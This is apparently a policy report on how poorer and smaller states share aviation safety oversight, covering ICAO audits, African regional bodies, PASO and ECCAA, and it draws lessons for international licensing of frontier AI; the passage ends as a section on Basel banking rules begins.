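The EU's ban on Kyrgyz airlines was harsher than the American freeze and lasted almost twenty years, but ten years in, Kyrgyzstan still had no aviation authority that could pass ICAO's audit. Kyrgyzstan eventually revised its aviation code and, between December 2025 and February 2026, reassessed every airline. The number of active operating certificates fell from 21 to eight. In March 2026 the company that runs the country's airports agreed to buy two Airbus aircraft for a state-owned airline, with plans to fly them to Germany. The EU lifted the ban in June. The timing may be a coincidence, but a government probably has more reason to get a ban lifted when its own airline would benefit.

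ICAO also used to set target scores. It dropped them from the 2026–2028 safety plan because high targets with short deadlines had discouraged the weakest states, which knew they could not meet them. ICAO now seeks progress on particular weaknesses, such as having at least 70% of states fund their safety authorities adequately by 2028. An AI treaty could discourage weak states in the same way if it gave every member only two years to meet the full licensing criteria.

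Trager and colleagues' proposal to withhold advanced chips from uncertified states would work much like the American freeze. It would affect a state that wants to expand its data centres, but a state with no AI industry and no plans for one would lose little by failing certification.

### Do the improvements last?

ICAO compared the results of states it audited more than once between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes these results as a sign that audits improve oversight, and the overall average did rise by almost five points. But scores fell nearly as often as they rose, so a state that does well in one audit may not do well in the next.

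These figures cover all repeat audits, whether or not the state had received help, so they don't isolate the effect of assistance. ICAO also sometimes revises its questions, which can change a score without any change in the country. Even so, a fall of 15 points is large. An authority can lose that much capacity if a few inspectors leave and nobody trains their replacements, and small authorities are most at risk.

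Kyrgyzstan's record after 2019 is mixed. Halldale's *CAAi to Review Kyrgyz Republic’s State Safety Programme* (2022) reported that by December 2022 the transport ministry had brought in British advisers, with World Bank money, to review and update its state safety programme. ICAO's experts had helped to plan that programme nearly five years earlier. Such programmes need revising anyway, so the new contract does not prove that the earlier work had failed. In March 2026 EU assessors found a sound legal basis and significant progress, but training was still irregular and documents were not kept consistently. The loss of 13 certificates is also ambiguous. Some of those airlines might have been unfit for years, or the new rules might have been stricter.

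The case does show that outside support may have to continue for years. ICAO's project took a little over two years and removed the most serious concerns, but seven more years passed before the EU trusted the authority, which must still report to the EU regularly. If an AI treaty funded only two years of training, the recipient state would have to do the remaining work itself.

### Do the scores predict accidents?

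A high EI matters more if it is linked to safety. ICAO points out that fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began and are now far fewer than today's traffic would produce at the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. This is weak evidence for the audits, because aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training improved over the same years. ICAO also credits technology and other measures.

Comparing states with high and low scores would be a better test, but fatal accidents are now too rare for a comparison over a year or two to show much. There were ten worldwide in 2024 and four in 2025, among some 38 million flights. One accident caused 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025. At the 2024 rate of 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures, a country with 50,000 departures a year would expect one about every 74 years. At twice that rate, it would expect one every 37 years. A government could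 therefore run a poor authority for decades without a fatal crash, and a crash in an authority's first year wouldn't show that the authority was poor.

Some of a country's aviation safety also comes from abroad. A small airline may fly well-designed foreign aircraft with pilots trained in other countries, and foreign authorities may inspect it when it lands. EI measures only what the airline's own government contributes, so it is more useful for finding out what a regulator cannot do than for predicting where crashes will happen.

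An AI treaty body would have even less evidence to work with, because there is no long record of frontier AI disasters to compare with the quality of national licensing. It would have to judge regulators by whether they found unlicensed projects, read test results properly and made companies correct problems. In aviation, states score worst on getting problems corrected.

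## Africa's regional aviation safety bodies

Many states will never have enough aviation to keep a full team of inspectors busy, however much training ICAO gives them. A country with two small airlines needs someone who can judge how they handle dangerous cargo, but perhaps only for a few weeks a year. Neighbouring states can share such specialists through a regional safety oversight organization (RSOO), which advises its members' aviation authorities and may do some of their inspections.

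A regional body may also find it easier to recruit and keep experts than a government with low pay scales, according to ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011). Governments can choose the body's legal form. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is a regional safety oversight organisation with powers under EU law, while some others are cooperation projects run under an ICAO programme. ICAO prefers a formal agreement between governments because it commits them more firmly and makes delegation easier.

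Africa's six regional safety oversight organizations are probably a better guide than the EU's AI Office to what poorer countries could build together. The AI Office also works for a group of states, but those states are mostly rich and share a legislature and a court.

### Three levels of empowerment

ICAO's guidance distinguishes three levels of empowerment, according to how much of the regulator's job the members hand over. The last column of the table applies the same levels to AI.

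| Level | What the regional body does | When an airline applies for a certificate | When a company applies for an AI licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice and coordination | Drafts model rules, trains inspectors, arranges loans of staff | National inspectors examine the airline, using the body's checklist | National officials assess the model, using a shared guide |
| 2. Operational assistance | Carries out technical tasks for a state | The body's inspectors examine the airline and the state decides | A shared team tests the model and the state decides |
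| 3. Certification | Exercises a function in the state's place | The body examines the airline and issues the certificate | The body grants or refuses the licence |

EASA works at the third level when it approves a new type of aircraft. Most African RSOOs work mainly at the first level, with some tasks at the second.

The second level looks attractive for a state without an AI regulator because it provides expert testers and leaves the decision to the state. But the state's officials have to understand the testers' report. If they can't, they will probably follow the testers' recommendation, and the regional body will in effect be granting licences without the legal powers or accountability that the third level should bring.

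### Who answers for delegated work

Under the Chicago Convention, each state is responsible for safety oversight and cannot transfer that responsibility to a regional body. It can delegate tasks, such as inspecting an airline that wants a certificate, but according to ICAO it must keep enough capability to monitor the regional body's work. If a regional inspector misses a serious fault in an airline's maintenance, other governments can still hold the certifying state to account.

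Article 83 bis of the Convention, in force since 1997, is a narrow exception. It covers aircraft registered in one country but operated from another, usually under a lease. Suppose a Ghanaian airline leases an aircraft registered in Ireland. Ireland would normally have to supervise the aircraft's airworthiness, even if it never landed there. The two governments can agree to transfer this duty to Ghana, and Ireland is then no longer responsible for it. They can also transfer duties concerning crew licences, radio licences and the rules of the air.

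Other countries that have ratified Article 83 bis must respect the transfer of duties once ICAO has registered and published the agreement, or once the two governments have notified them directly. The duties can go only to the state where the aircraft's operator has its main place of business or, if it has none, its permanent residence. A government therefore cannot use the article to pass its duties to an RSOO or to give up supervising its own airlines.

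An AI treaty could include a similar clause for data centres with foreign customers. The host state could transfer the job of judging a model, and responsibility for the result, to the developer's home state. For most hosts, this would mean relying on the United States or China. The home state would have to agree, and it might see little benefit in taking responsibility for a training run abroad. Without such a clause, a host that relied on another country's tests would still be responsible for the licence.

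In *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan*, an EU-funded draft study of African regional safety oversight organisations (RSOOs), Konzali, Foillard and Zizi (2025) recommend a written agreement between the RSOO and each state that uses it. They say the RSOO should accept a task only if it has the staff, and the state should be able to cancel the arrangement. They also recommend delegating certification, surveillance and enforcement together, so that the people who approve a company also follow up its problems.

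Several of the six bodies work without such agreements. The RSOO in Central Africa, for example, inspects at a member's request but has no agreement with any requesting state that specifies the service.

### Unpaid contributions and unfilled posts

Konzali and colleagues interviewed officials from all six RSOOs, ICAO's regional offices and several governments, mostly in mid-2024. The problems went well beyond a lack of money, which people who run underfunded bodies have a reason to stress.

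| Body | Members | Main income | Passenger charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAC (air traffic services, mostly in French-speaking Africa) | 18 | ASECNA, the air traffic service it supervises | None |
| ACSAC (West African monetary union), with a temporary unit, URSAC, in its place | 8 | The union's budget | Rate set in 2018, collection not started |
| ASSA-AC (Central Africa) | 6 | A regional subsidy and state contributions | Agreed, not started |
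| BAGASOO (West Africa) | 7 | State contributions | Planned for 2012, not started |
| CASSOA (East Africa) | 8 | State contributions, with some donor money | None |
| SASO (southern Africa) | 12 | 60% donors and others, 40% states | Rejected by ministers |

In Central Africa, each of ASSA-AC's six members owes about €100,000 a year. Only two had paid, and the body had received 10% of the total, so those two apparently paid less than their full share. It had also received only half of its regional subsidy. In East Africa, late contributions have forced CASSOA to cut back its planned work.

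These sums are small compared with the cost of testing AI. Twenty countries could share the budget of a body like Britain's AI Security Institute only if they all paid every year. Most of ASSA-AC's members did not pay even €100,000 for a body that helps keep their own airlines safe. A joint AI regulator would need a source of income that did not depend on twenty finance ministries agreeing to pay each year.

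Donors do not fill the gap, because they mostly pay for particular projects, such as workshops, training courses and software, and leave the running costs to the members. The RSOOs also provide most of their services free.

The RSOOs are short of staff because they are short of money. Many planned posts are empty, and technical experts make up a small share of existing staff. SASO covers only a few disciplines, such as aircraft operations, airworthiness and pilot licensing, and has a single expert in most of them. If that person leaves, work in that discipline may stop. SASO also wanted a lawyer and an IT specialist, but the committee of its member states refused because it doubted SASO could keep paying them. National officials do the work instead.

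Borrowing inspectors from national authorities in this way partly defeats the purpose of an RSOO, since those authorities join because they have too few of their own. Konzali and colleagues warn that members may come to see the RSOO as an extra burden. An AI body that relied on experts lent by its members would have the same problem, and it would be worse if most members had no experts to lend.

A regional safety oversight organization (RSOO) with two experts in each discipline, to reduce dependence on single experts, would cost an estimated $3.94 million a year. About half of that would go to salaries and an eighth to training. The total is roughly a twentieth of the AI Security Institute's annual funding.

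AAMAC has a steadier income than the others, but most of it comes from ASECNA, which provides air traffic services in many African countries. AAMAC's main job is to certify and supervise ASECNA. Konzali and colleagues argue that this funding is unsustainable in the long term. It also creates a conflict of interest, because ASECNA could weaken its supervisor by paying less. AI companies could easily afford to pay for their own regulation, but a licensing body that depended on one or two of them would need protection from the same pressure. A fixed, legally required fee for every applicant would be safer than a negotiated contribution.

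### Overlapping members and separate rules

African states join regional safety oversight organisations (RSOOs) mostly through regional economic communities, and many belong to more than one. The Democratic Republic of Congo is a member of both East Africa's CASSOA and southern Africa's SASO, and takes part in some activities of Central Africa's ASSA-AC. It does not intend to choose between them and would rather join whichever projects interest it. Tanzania contributes to both CASSOA and SASO but does practical work mainly with CASSOA.

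Belonging to two regional safety oversight organisations (RSOOs) does little harm while they only run workshops, but it matters more once they start inspecting, because an inspector needs one set of rules and each RSOO writes its own. Konzali and colleagues suggest that states that cannot leave an RSOO for diplomatic reasons should stay members in name and choose one body for common rules and delegated work.

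Even states that belong to a single RSOO often don't adopt its rules. CASSOA, SASO and BAGASOO write model regulations, which each member must put into national law. Some members are slow, some change the text, and one of southern Africa's main aviation countries has not aligned its regulations with SASO's at all. AAMAC's members promised by treaty to adopt its regulations, but only the most advanced have done so. The others seem to apply them anyway, which may work unless an airline or airport challenges a decision in court.

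Regulations of the West African monetary union and its Central African counterpart apply directly in their member states, as EU regulations do, so national parliaments do not have to pass them. Each union also has a court to settle disputes. This is a strong reason for an AI pool to build on an existing union where there is one. Ten states without such a union could agree on common licensing criteria in a year and then wait much longer for their parliaments to pass them.

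The organisations that help states also duplicate some of each other's work. A state preparing for an ICAO audit may ask for help from ICAO's regional office, its RSOO, the African Civil Aviation Commission and a foreign donor, often without telling each about the others. Visiting experts may not know the latest regional rules, so their advice can conflict with what the RSOO has taught. The RSOO could coordinate this help, as Konzali and colleagues recommend, but only if governments and donors agreed to go through it.

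### Why merging should wait

The six bodies are underfunded, and their memberships overlap. Konzali and colleagues considered several mergers, including CASSOA with SASO and BAGASOO with its French-speaking neighbours, but advised leaving them all until later. They recommended that each body first settle its membership, legal powers, staff and income, then take on more delegated work, and only then consider a merger.

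Their main reason is that negotiations could take years, during which nobody would get better inspections. The West African monetary union, for example, founded ACSAC in 2013, but ACSAC had still not started work by early 2025 because its members had not settled the arrangements for hosting it. The union set up URSAC in 2020 to do the job in the meantime. URSAC works satisfactorily, but it is a unit of the union's commission and lacks the independence that an RSOO should have.

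A bigger regional body is not necessarily better. Below about six members, the fixed costs of an office are too high for the work it does. Above 12 to 15, coordination takes up more of the staff's time. These limits are rules of thumb based on the existing bodies. The right size for an AI body might be quite different, since a few large training runs could occupy a whole team while most members had no applications.

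Konzali and colleagues propose that governments and regional communities provide at least 30% of the RSOOs' basic budget, with the rest coming mainly from charges on passengers and flights. A global organisation such as ICAO or the airlines' association, IATA, would collect the charges and pay them directly to the RSOOs, so that governments could no longer delay the money.

Under one proposal, each government would contribute $100 for every dollar of its country's GDP per person, so a country with a GDP of $2,000 per person would pay $200,000. The proposal calls this fair and proportionate, but the formula ignores population. Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, would pay more than Nigeria, which has over 200 million. A formula based on air traffic would seem fairer, and an AI body could similarly charge members by the computing power on their territory.

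### BAGASOO

BAGASOO, the Banjul Accord Group Aviation Safety Oversight Organization, has some advantages that the other bodies lack. Its seven members are Cabo Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and none belongs to another regional safety oversight organization. Their ministers signed its founding agreement in June 2009. The heads of the seven national authorities form its board, and its mandate covers every area of safety oversight.

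BAGASOO drafts model laws, trains inspectors, audits members on request and helps them examine airlines and airports. Much of the practical work relies on a pool of qualified national inspectors. An inspector from Ghana who goes to Liberia under this scheme counts as a BAGASOO official during the job and may take instructions only from BAGASOO, which helps protect the inspector from pressure by either government. A pool of AI evaluators would need a similar rule, particularly if some of them normally worked for a state competing for the same data centre.

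BAGASOO's members share 40% of its budget equally and divide the other 60% according to how much aviation each has. Konzali and colleagues found that BAGASOO depends on these contributions, and apparently on one member's in particular. They don't name the member, but Nigeria has by far the largest aviation industry in the group. A body that depends on its largest member may find it hard to criticise that member's regulator. BAGASOO also has to serve countries with very different needs, and rules written for Nigeria's airlines may be too complicated for Gambia to apply.

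The founding agreement also allows BAGASOO to be funded by a safety charge. Member states were supposed to introduce one in 2012, proposed at one dollar for each departing international passenger, but had not done so by February 2025. BAGASOO cannot impose the charge itself, and it is not backed by a regional union that could.

If governments paid 30% of BAGASOO's $3.94 million basic budget, a one-dollar ticket charge on about 2.8 million departing passengers would cover the rest. But the first government to introduce the charge would make flights from its own airports slightly more expensive, while its neighbours would benefit from a stronger BAGASOO whether or not they charged it too. In southern Africa, ministers rejected a similar tax because air travel was already expensive.

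BAGASOO's members have also been reluctant to delegate much authority to it, on grounds of sovereignty. It inspects only when a state asks, and the state makes the final decision. Some members have signed agreements that define the service, but this is uncommon. The members' reluctance is understandable, since a government would still be responsible if BAGASOO made a mistake. But BAGASOO cannot plan its staffing without knowing what work members will request, and a government can avoid an unwelcome inspection by not asking for one.

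### Did BAGASOO raise its members' scores?

BAGASOO's members have reportedly raised their average ICAO audit score, known as EI, from 40% to 63%. The world average rose by about six points in the decade to 2024, so a 23-point gain would be impressive even if it took longer than a decade. The group would still be below the world average.

BAGASOO's work could plausibly have contributed, because its model laws and inspectors' manuals cover many of the questions in an ICAO audit and small authorities would have struggled to write them alone. African RSOOs also help their members prepare for audits, though this may improve the paperwork more than the inspections.

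Over the same years, ICAO had a special programme for Africa, and foreign donors paid for a lot of training and advice in the same countries. Konzali and colleagues attribute the continent's better scores to all of these efforts together, including the RSOOs, and add that nobody coordinated them very well. Scores for qualified staff also rose sharply across Western and Central Africa, where most states do not belong to BAGASOO.

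An average can also hide large differences between members. If four of the seven states had gained 40 points each and the other three had gained none, the average would have risen by almost 23 points. Reforms in a few national authorities could then explain most of the increase. States with low starting scores also have more easy improvements to make, such as passing an aviation law.

A better test would compare BAGASOO's members with similar West African states outside it, over the same years and with the same audit questions. It would also check whether the members that used BAGASOO's inspectors most improved most, especially in surveillance and in resolving safety issues. BAGASOO can reasonably claim some of the credit, but without such a comparison the 23 points do not measure its effect.

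### From recognition to a voluntary score

A state that wants to delegate needs to know whether the regional body is competent. ICAO's first solution was the Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS), under which it would have recognised regional bodies as fit for particular work. A forum of RSOOs held in Eswatini in 2017 adopted the idea, and ICAO's governing council and assembly approved it in 2019.

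Between 2019 and 2023, ICAO replaced the planned recognition with a score. In 2024 it renamed the scheme the RSOO and RAIO Assessment Programme (RRAP), where RAIOs are regional bodies that investigate accidents. ICAO's assembly confirmed the change in 2025. According to ICAO, the score indicates how much confidence states can have when they delegate tasks to a body.

Recognition would have given a small state a clear answer. With a score, the state has to judge whether, say, 70% is good enough for the task it wants to hand over, and it may be looking for help because it has nobody who can judge. But a score also shows a body where it needs to improve, and lets a weak body take part without being publicly refused.

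The assessment is voluntary, and the regional body pays ICAO's costs. The bodies most likely to apply are therefore those that expect to do well and can afford it, but states most need a warning about the others. ICAO plans to simplify its fee system to make taking part easier.

Few bodies have been assessed so far. Before the pandemic, ICAO ran trial assessments of BAGASOO, the Central American agency ACSA and the Pacific Aviation Safety Office. CASSOA completed the first assessment under the revised scheme in October 2024. The assessment covered its general organisation and airworthiness work, so the result is little evidence of how well it would license pilots. AAMAC is due for assessment by the end of 2026, and the Pacific office may follow in 2027.

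For AI, a separate assessment for each task would be useful, because a team that is good at testing models' hacking abilities may know little about biology or data-centre security. But a state without a technical regulator would probably need a plain statement of which tasks the team was fit to do, as GASOS might have provided. It would be safer to make the assessment compulsory for any body that does licensing work, and to pay for it from the treaty's common budget.

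ICAO and EASA also held a forum on the future of regional bodies, in Georgetown, Guyana, on 29 and 30 September 2026. Its agenda included delegation, staffing and sustainable funding, according to Kaieteur News' *Delegates from nearly 60 countries in Georgetown for global aviation safety forum* (2026). Funding was already a concern at the previous forum, in Nairobi in 2023, which requested the study that Konzali and colleagues later wrote.

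The most concrete result was a reported offer from ICAO, EASA and the FAA of money and technical support to make CASSOS, the Caribbean's regional body, fully operational. Ignite News' *Aviation Operators Commend Guyana Meetings, Urge Stronger Regional Safety Oversight* (2026) carried the report, which came from a statement by Guyana's association of aviation operators after the forum and a Caribbean meeting the next day. The statement is an industry group's account, not an agreed conclusion of the forum, and it gives no amounts or dates. If the donors follow their usual practice in Africa, they will pay for training and equipment, and CASSOS will still need its members to pay the inspectors' salaries.

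## Shared aviation oversight in the Pacific and the Eastern Caribbean

Several island states in the Pacific and the Eastern Caribbean have about 100,000 people or fewer, so they find it even harder than most African states to staff an aviation authority. Pacific states share an inspectorate, the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), which examines airlines and airports for governments that keep their own authorities and sign their own certificates. Six Eastern Caribbean countries share a regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA), which issues certificates and imposes fines.

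Small states that host AI data centres could choose between the same two designs.

### PASO's hired inspectors

Four Pacific governments signed the treaty behind the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) in 2004, ten eventually ratified it, and PASO became a regional safety body in 2008. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) lent money to set it up. In its own evaluation of the project, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, ADB concluded that PASO's early management was weak. Some members also wanted better and more transparent financial management. PASO relied on experienced staff from richer countries, and ADB expected developing local experts to take many years. The bank still thought a regional office was better than hiring another country's inspectors, because the office could also give members dedicated advice and administrative help.

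In 2013, the World Bank began a project to reform the office. According to PASO (2022), the office was then very small, lacked strategic direction and had too little income to keep going. The project changed the office's management, improved its procedures and prepared business plans. PASO called the project an outstanding success when it ended in November 2022.

PASO's workload grew. According to Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services* (2022), PASO completed 519 audit workdays for its members in 2019, 239 in 2020, when the pandemic began, and a record 683 in 2021. The 2021 total is about what three full-time inspectors would work in a year, or 68 days for each of the treaty's ten states. During the pandemic, PASO did most of its work remotely. The figures count days worked, so they don't show how many faults the airlines and airports corrected.

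ICAO (2026) gave a less favorable account in a roadmap it presented to the region's aviation chiefs in September. PASO had no full-time technical inspectors until late 2025, when it appointed one for airports. It mostly sends contractors, and the state that requests them pays. The contractors report what they find and recommend corrections, but the government has to enforce those corrections. PASO may well have become better managed even though it still has almost no inspectors of its own.

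PASO also has no process for showing that its contractors are competent, and its members don't ask for one. A state that used its own inspector would have to prove the inspector's competence to ICAO. A government that hired outsiders to test an AI model could also fail to check their competence, so a treaty body should check the testers' qualifications as well as their reports.

National laws limit what PASO can do. In most of the Pacific states, the main aviation law does not let the government delegate some oversight functions to a regional body. These laws often give outside inspectors neither enforcement powers nor protection from lawsuits. PASO currently helps only with surveillance of companies that already hold certificates. ICAO wants PASO to carry out technical tasks at the second of ICAO's three levels of empowerment, but the roadmap implies that PASO has not yet formally reached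 the first.

### ICAO's plan for 2026–2030

ICAO's roadmap covers 13 Pacific island states, three of which (Micronesia, Palau and the Marshall Islands) don't belong to the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO). Fiji and Papua New Guinea have made significant progress, and each has more than 70 oversight staff. Many of the others have fewer than 15 people for all areas of safety and security. ICAO considers a complete national capability "unlikely to be sustainable" for most of them, and sees a stronger PASO as the only practical option for states without the resources to build their own.

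ICAO's safety oversight audits give each state an effective implementation score, which is the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. Fiji scores about 76% and Papua New Guinea about 81%. The other nine Pacific island states that have been audited average about 30%, and Kiribati and Tuvalu have never been audited.

The average score for the 11 audited states was almost the same in 2025 (36.73%) as in 2019 (36.79%), but most of those states had no audit in between. Nauru's score dates from 2008, and four others date from 2010. The scores therefore measure how far behind these states were at their last audit, and can't be used to judge whether PASO's reforms have helped since then.

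Governments have also been slow to give PASO a stronger legal basis. They have drafted an amended treaty, but it still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. ICAO hopes it will be ratified by the end of 2027. Without it, each state can decide how far and how fast to cooperate.

Many Pacific states have similar aviation rules because they adopted New Zealand's, which makes it easier for one inspector to work in several countries. Micronesia, Palau and the Marshall Islands use American rules. These borrowed rules are often not adapted to local conditions and, as in other regions, can fall behind ICAO's standards. If each government modernised its rules separately, PASO would lose the advantage of a common set.

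The roadmap lists 25 deliverables, with an estimated total cost of about $13 million between 2026 and 2030.

| Purpose | Number of deliverables | Estimated cost | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 | $8.16 million | A regional training centre, $6.41 million |
| ICAO's support and expert missions | 8 | $2.67 million | Missions to help states correct audit findings, $1.33 million |
| National laws, delegation and PASO | 9 | $2.18 million | An expert on delegation to work at PASO, $0.86 million |
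| Coordinating donors | 2 | $0.02 million | An online platform that shows who is helping whom |

Almost half of the roadmap's money would go to one training centre. The centre could ease the shortage of inspectors if its graduates stayed at the region's aviation authorities, but none of the roadmap's 25 deliverables funds permanent inspectors at the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO). ICAO says that PASO needs a sustainable source of income. Ministers have discussed where it would come from but have not decided. Donors would provide most of the roadmap's money, and PASO already relies on support from Australia, New Zealand and the World Bank.

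Reforming national laws and operating rules would cost only $400,000, and the table lists no cost for ratifying the treaty. Yet ICAO expects the legal problems to take longest to fix, and PASO cannot take on much delegated work until governments fix them. The plan's success depends heavily on parliaments, which donors cannot hurry by spending more. ICAO rates the plan as high-risk unless everyone involved commits to it, and has no alternative if the most important deliverables fail.

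### One authority for six countries

ECCAA regulates aviation for six members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS): Grenada, Dominica, Saint Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Their shared aviation directorate became an OECS institution in 1982, according to ATC Network's *ECCAA*. In 2002 their heads of government decided to replace it with an autonomous, self-financing authority, according to slides by ECCAA (2005). Ministers signed the founding agreement in October 2003. Five parliaments had enacted it by October 2004, and Grenada's act followed in November.

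The agreement, reproduced in the Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority Agreement Act* (2004), gives ECCAA much more power than PASO has. ECCAA can issue licences and certificates, enforce aviation rules, impose fines and charge fees. Each government appoints one member of its board, which decides by majority vote, so a single government cannot block a decision. But ECCAA can only recommend new regulations, which each country must adopt separately, and all six countries must agree to change the agreement itself.

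ECCAA was meant to fund itself from fees for certificates, services and the use of the upper airspace. If these don't cover its budget, the member states must by law pay the difference, in shares set by their finance ministers. States have still fallen behind on their payments, and in May 2020 the heads of government agreed to settle their arrears to ECCAA, according to the OECS's *Communiqué* (2020). They also considered copying Antigua and Barbuda, which sets aside airport or other fees for its contribution.

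ECCAA has its headquarters in Antigua and, according to its website, outstations in the other member states. Pooling lets six countries share one specialist in each field, at least for work that doesn't require someone on every island. A presentation by Donald MacPhail, ECCAA's director general at the time of the 2020 meeting, listed the combined staff and affordable costs among the benefits and set a goal of raising EI to 90%.

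ECCAA is a long way from that goal. ICAO gives ECCAA's member states one shared score, which was apparently 48.72% in October 2024 (Méndez, 2024, *Analysis of ANS USOAP Results for the Eastern Caribbean*). Their score in air navigation, which includes air traffic control, was only 9.26% in a March 2019 audit. It had risen to 46.3% by a follow-up mission in December 2023, still below the Caribbean average of 61%.

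ICAO runs an assistance programme for ECCAA, with support from Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. The programme covers ECCAA's funding, organisation and powers as well as its technical work. One aim is to restore the region's Category 1 rating in the American safety assessment.

### Three reforms and six legislatures

The Eastern Caribbean reached Category 1 soon after it founded ECCAA. A report in Searchlight (2006) described the achievement in March 2006, although the heads of government later dated it from 2007, according to Caribbean News Global. In 2019 the FAA reviewed ECCAA and made 14 recommendations for keeping the rating. ECCAA quickly carried out 11 of them, many of which were administrative. The other three needed legal changes in every member state:

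- Each state had to finish adopting and publishing its safety oversight regulations.
- Each state had to pass a law to implement Article 83 bis, which lets countries transfer responsibility for leased aircraft.
- Each state had to give ECCAA's director general the power to write and revise operating regulations.

The member states had not finished these changes when the FAA put the region in Category 2 in May 2020 (FAA 2020). The third change would have closed a gap in the 2003 agreement, which let ECCAA apply the rules but not write them.

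The heads of government promised to act quickly and sent diplomats to Washington. Two years later, ministers signed a declaration of intent to harmonise their laws and strengthen ECCAA. Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022) reported that some countries had met the standards at the time of the downgrade, but others were "well below" them. Antigua.news' *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* (2025) reported that recovery still depended on new laws in the member states in March 2025.

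In late 2025, ECCAA's new director general, Anthony Whittier, said the major regulatory reforms were complete. The FAA still had to make a preliminary visit and then a formal assessment, according to Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*. The legal work had taken about six years after the FAA's review, and the region was still in Category 2 that December.

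The downgrade did limited commercial damage at first, which may partly explain the delay. ch-aviation found that it affected only two routes, both flown by the Antiguan airline LIAT, to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. LIAT could continue those flights at their existing level, and American airlines could keep bringing tourists. By July 2025 the rating was a bigger obstacle. LIAT wanted to fly to both territories, but Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, said it could not until the region regained Category 1 (Antigua.news, *LIAT will soon have flight clearance for U.S territories says PM*, 2025).

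Antigua could not solve this problem alone. Its aviation minister, Charles Fernandez, told parliament that every country under ECCAA had to reach the standard, even if Antigua was "right up there" (Antigua News Room, *Fernandez Says Antigua Preparing for Critical Aviation Audit*, 2025). A shared rating gives each government a reason to press its neighbours, but it also lets the slowest legislature hold back the rest. An AI treaty that certified states as a group would have the same problem. If uncertified states could not buy advanced chips, a country with a data centre might lose its supply because a neighbour without one had not passed the required law.

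Montserrat, a British territory that also belongs to the OECS, kept its Category 1 rating because the UK's aviation authority oversees it. Delegating to a large, competent regulator can therefore work well for a very small place. An independent country such as Grenada could not copy the arrangement exactly, because Britain would not have the international responsibility for Grenada that it has for Montserrat.

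### Legal power, money, size and history

ECCAA scored 49%, well above the 30% average of the nine weaker Pacific states. Its greater legal power probably explains part of the gap. ECCAA can act when its inspectors find a serious fault, whereas a PASO contractor writes a report for an authority that may have nobody to follow it up. But ECCAA already had these powers when it scored 9% in air navigation, and that score rose to 46% before its members had finished the legal reforms. Other changes, such as ICAO's assistance, better procedures or more staff, must therefore explain much of the rise.

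Money and staff seem to matter at least as much. Fiji and Papua New Guinea kept their own regulators, funded more than 70 staff each, and now score far above ECCAA. A country that can afford this may have little need for a shared regulator. Neither PASO nor ECCAA has had a secure income, although ECCAA can at least charge fees in its own name.

Population alone is a poor explanation, since the Solomon Islands has more people than ECCAA's six countries combined but scores 32%. Distance may matter more. The Eastern Caribbean islands lie close together, while PASO's inspectors may need several long flights to reach one airport. Distance would be less of a problem for AI, since experts can test models and read logs remotely, but someone would still have to visit the data centre.

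A shared legal tradition probably made it easier to found ECCAA. Its members are all former British colonies with similar laws, and they share a supreme court, whose chief justice can appoint arbitrators if they disagree about the agreement. But similar laws did not help six legislatures pass three reforms quickly. Most of PASO's members also have similar aviation rules, borrowed from New Zealand, but still have not ratified their new treaty.

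Two cases cannot separate these causes, because the regions differ in all of them. The scores also come from different years, and some of the Pacific ones are older than PASO's reforms. Comparing ECCAA with its neighbours does not show whether a shared regulator is better than a national one either. Barbados has its own regulator and scored 51.61%, almost the same as ECCAA, though ICAO last visited it in 2013. Curaçao also has its own, and was still trying to reach Category 1 in October 2026, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *MFK Prepares Aviation Reform Legislation Aimed at Securing FAA Category 1 Status*. A better test would be to audit the Pacific states again now, let some of them delegate certification to PASO, and compare their results with the others' a few years later.

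Another reason ECCAA's members accepted a shared regulator may be that they already had a joint directorate, so they did not have to close six national authorities and move their staff and powers elsewhere. Pacific governments would have to give up more. States without an AI regulator are closer to the Caribbean position, because they have no existing agency that would defend its budget. They might find it easier to create a joint authority now than after each has set up its own small office.

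If they do, they should let the authority amend technical rules itself, perhaps with a fixed period for governments to object. Eastern Caribbean governments needed about six years to finish the reforms the FAA wanted. A compute threshold or a list of required model tests could be outdated long before six parliaments approved it.

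## Basel banking rules in developing countries

International aviation rules suit small countries reasonably well, even those that struggle to enforce them, because an airliner needs much the same maintenance in Samoa as in France. Banking rules suit small countries less well because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the world's largest financial centres, writes them mainly for big banks that operate across borders. Countries outside the committee have no duty to adopt these Basel standards, but most have adopted some of them. Similarly, a few states with AI companies would probably write the criteria for AI licensing, and many states without such companies would have to apply them.

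### What the standards require

The Basel Core Principles, first issued in 1997, describe a competent bank supervisor. It should be independent of politicians and banks, have enough staff and legal power, license and inspect banks, and require them to fix problems.

Three further agreements set rules for the banks themselves, mostly about capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under Basel I (1988), a bank's capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. Basel II (2004) kept the 8% but introduced finer risk weights, based on credit ratings or the bank's own models. It also made supervisors responsible for setting extra capital for individual banks. Basel III, agreed in stages after the 2008 financial crisis, defined capital more strictly and required banks to build up buffers in good years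 and hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It also required supervisors to judge when lending across the whole country was growing too fast.

*The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) uses page counts as a rough measure of how the work has grown. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600.

### One bank, two capital ratios

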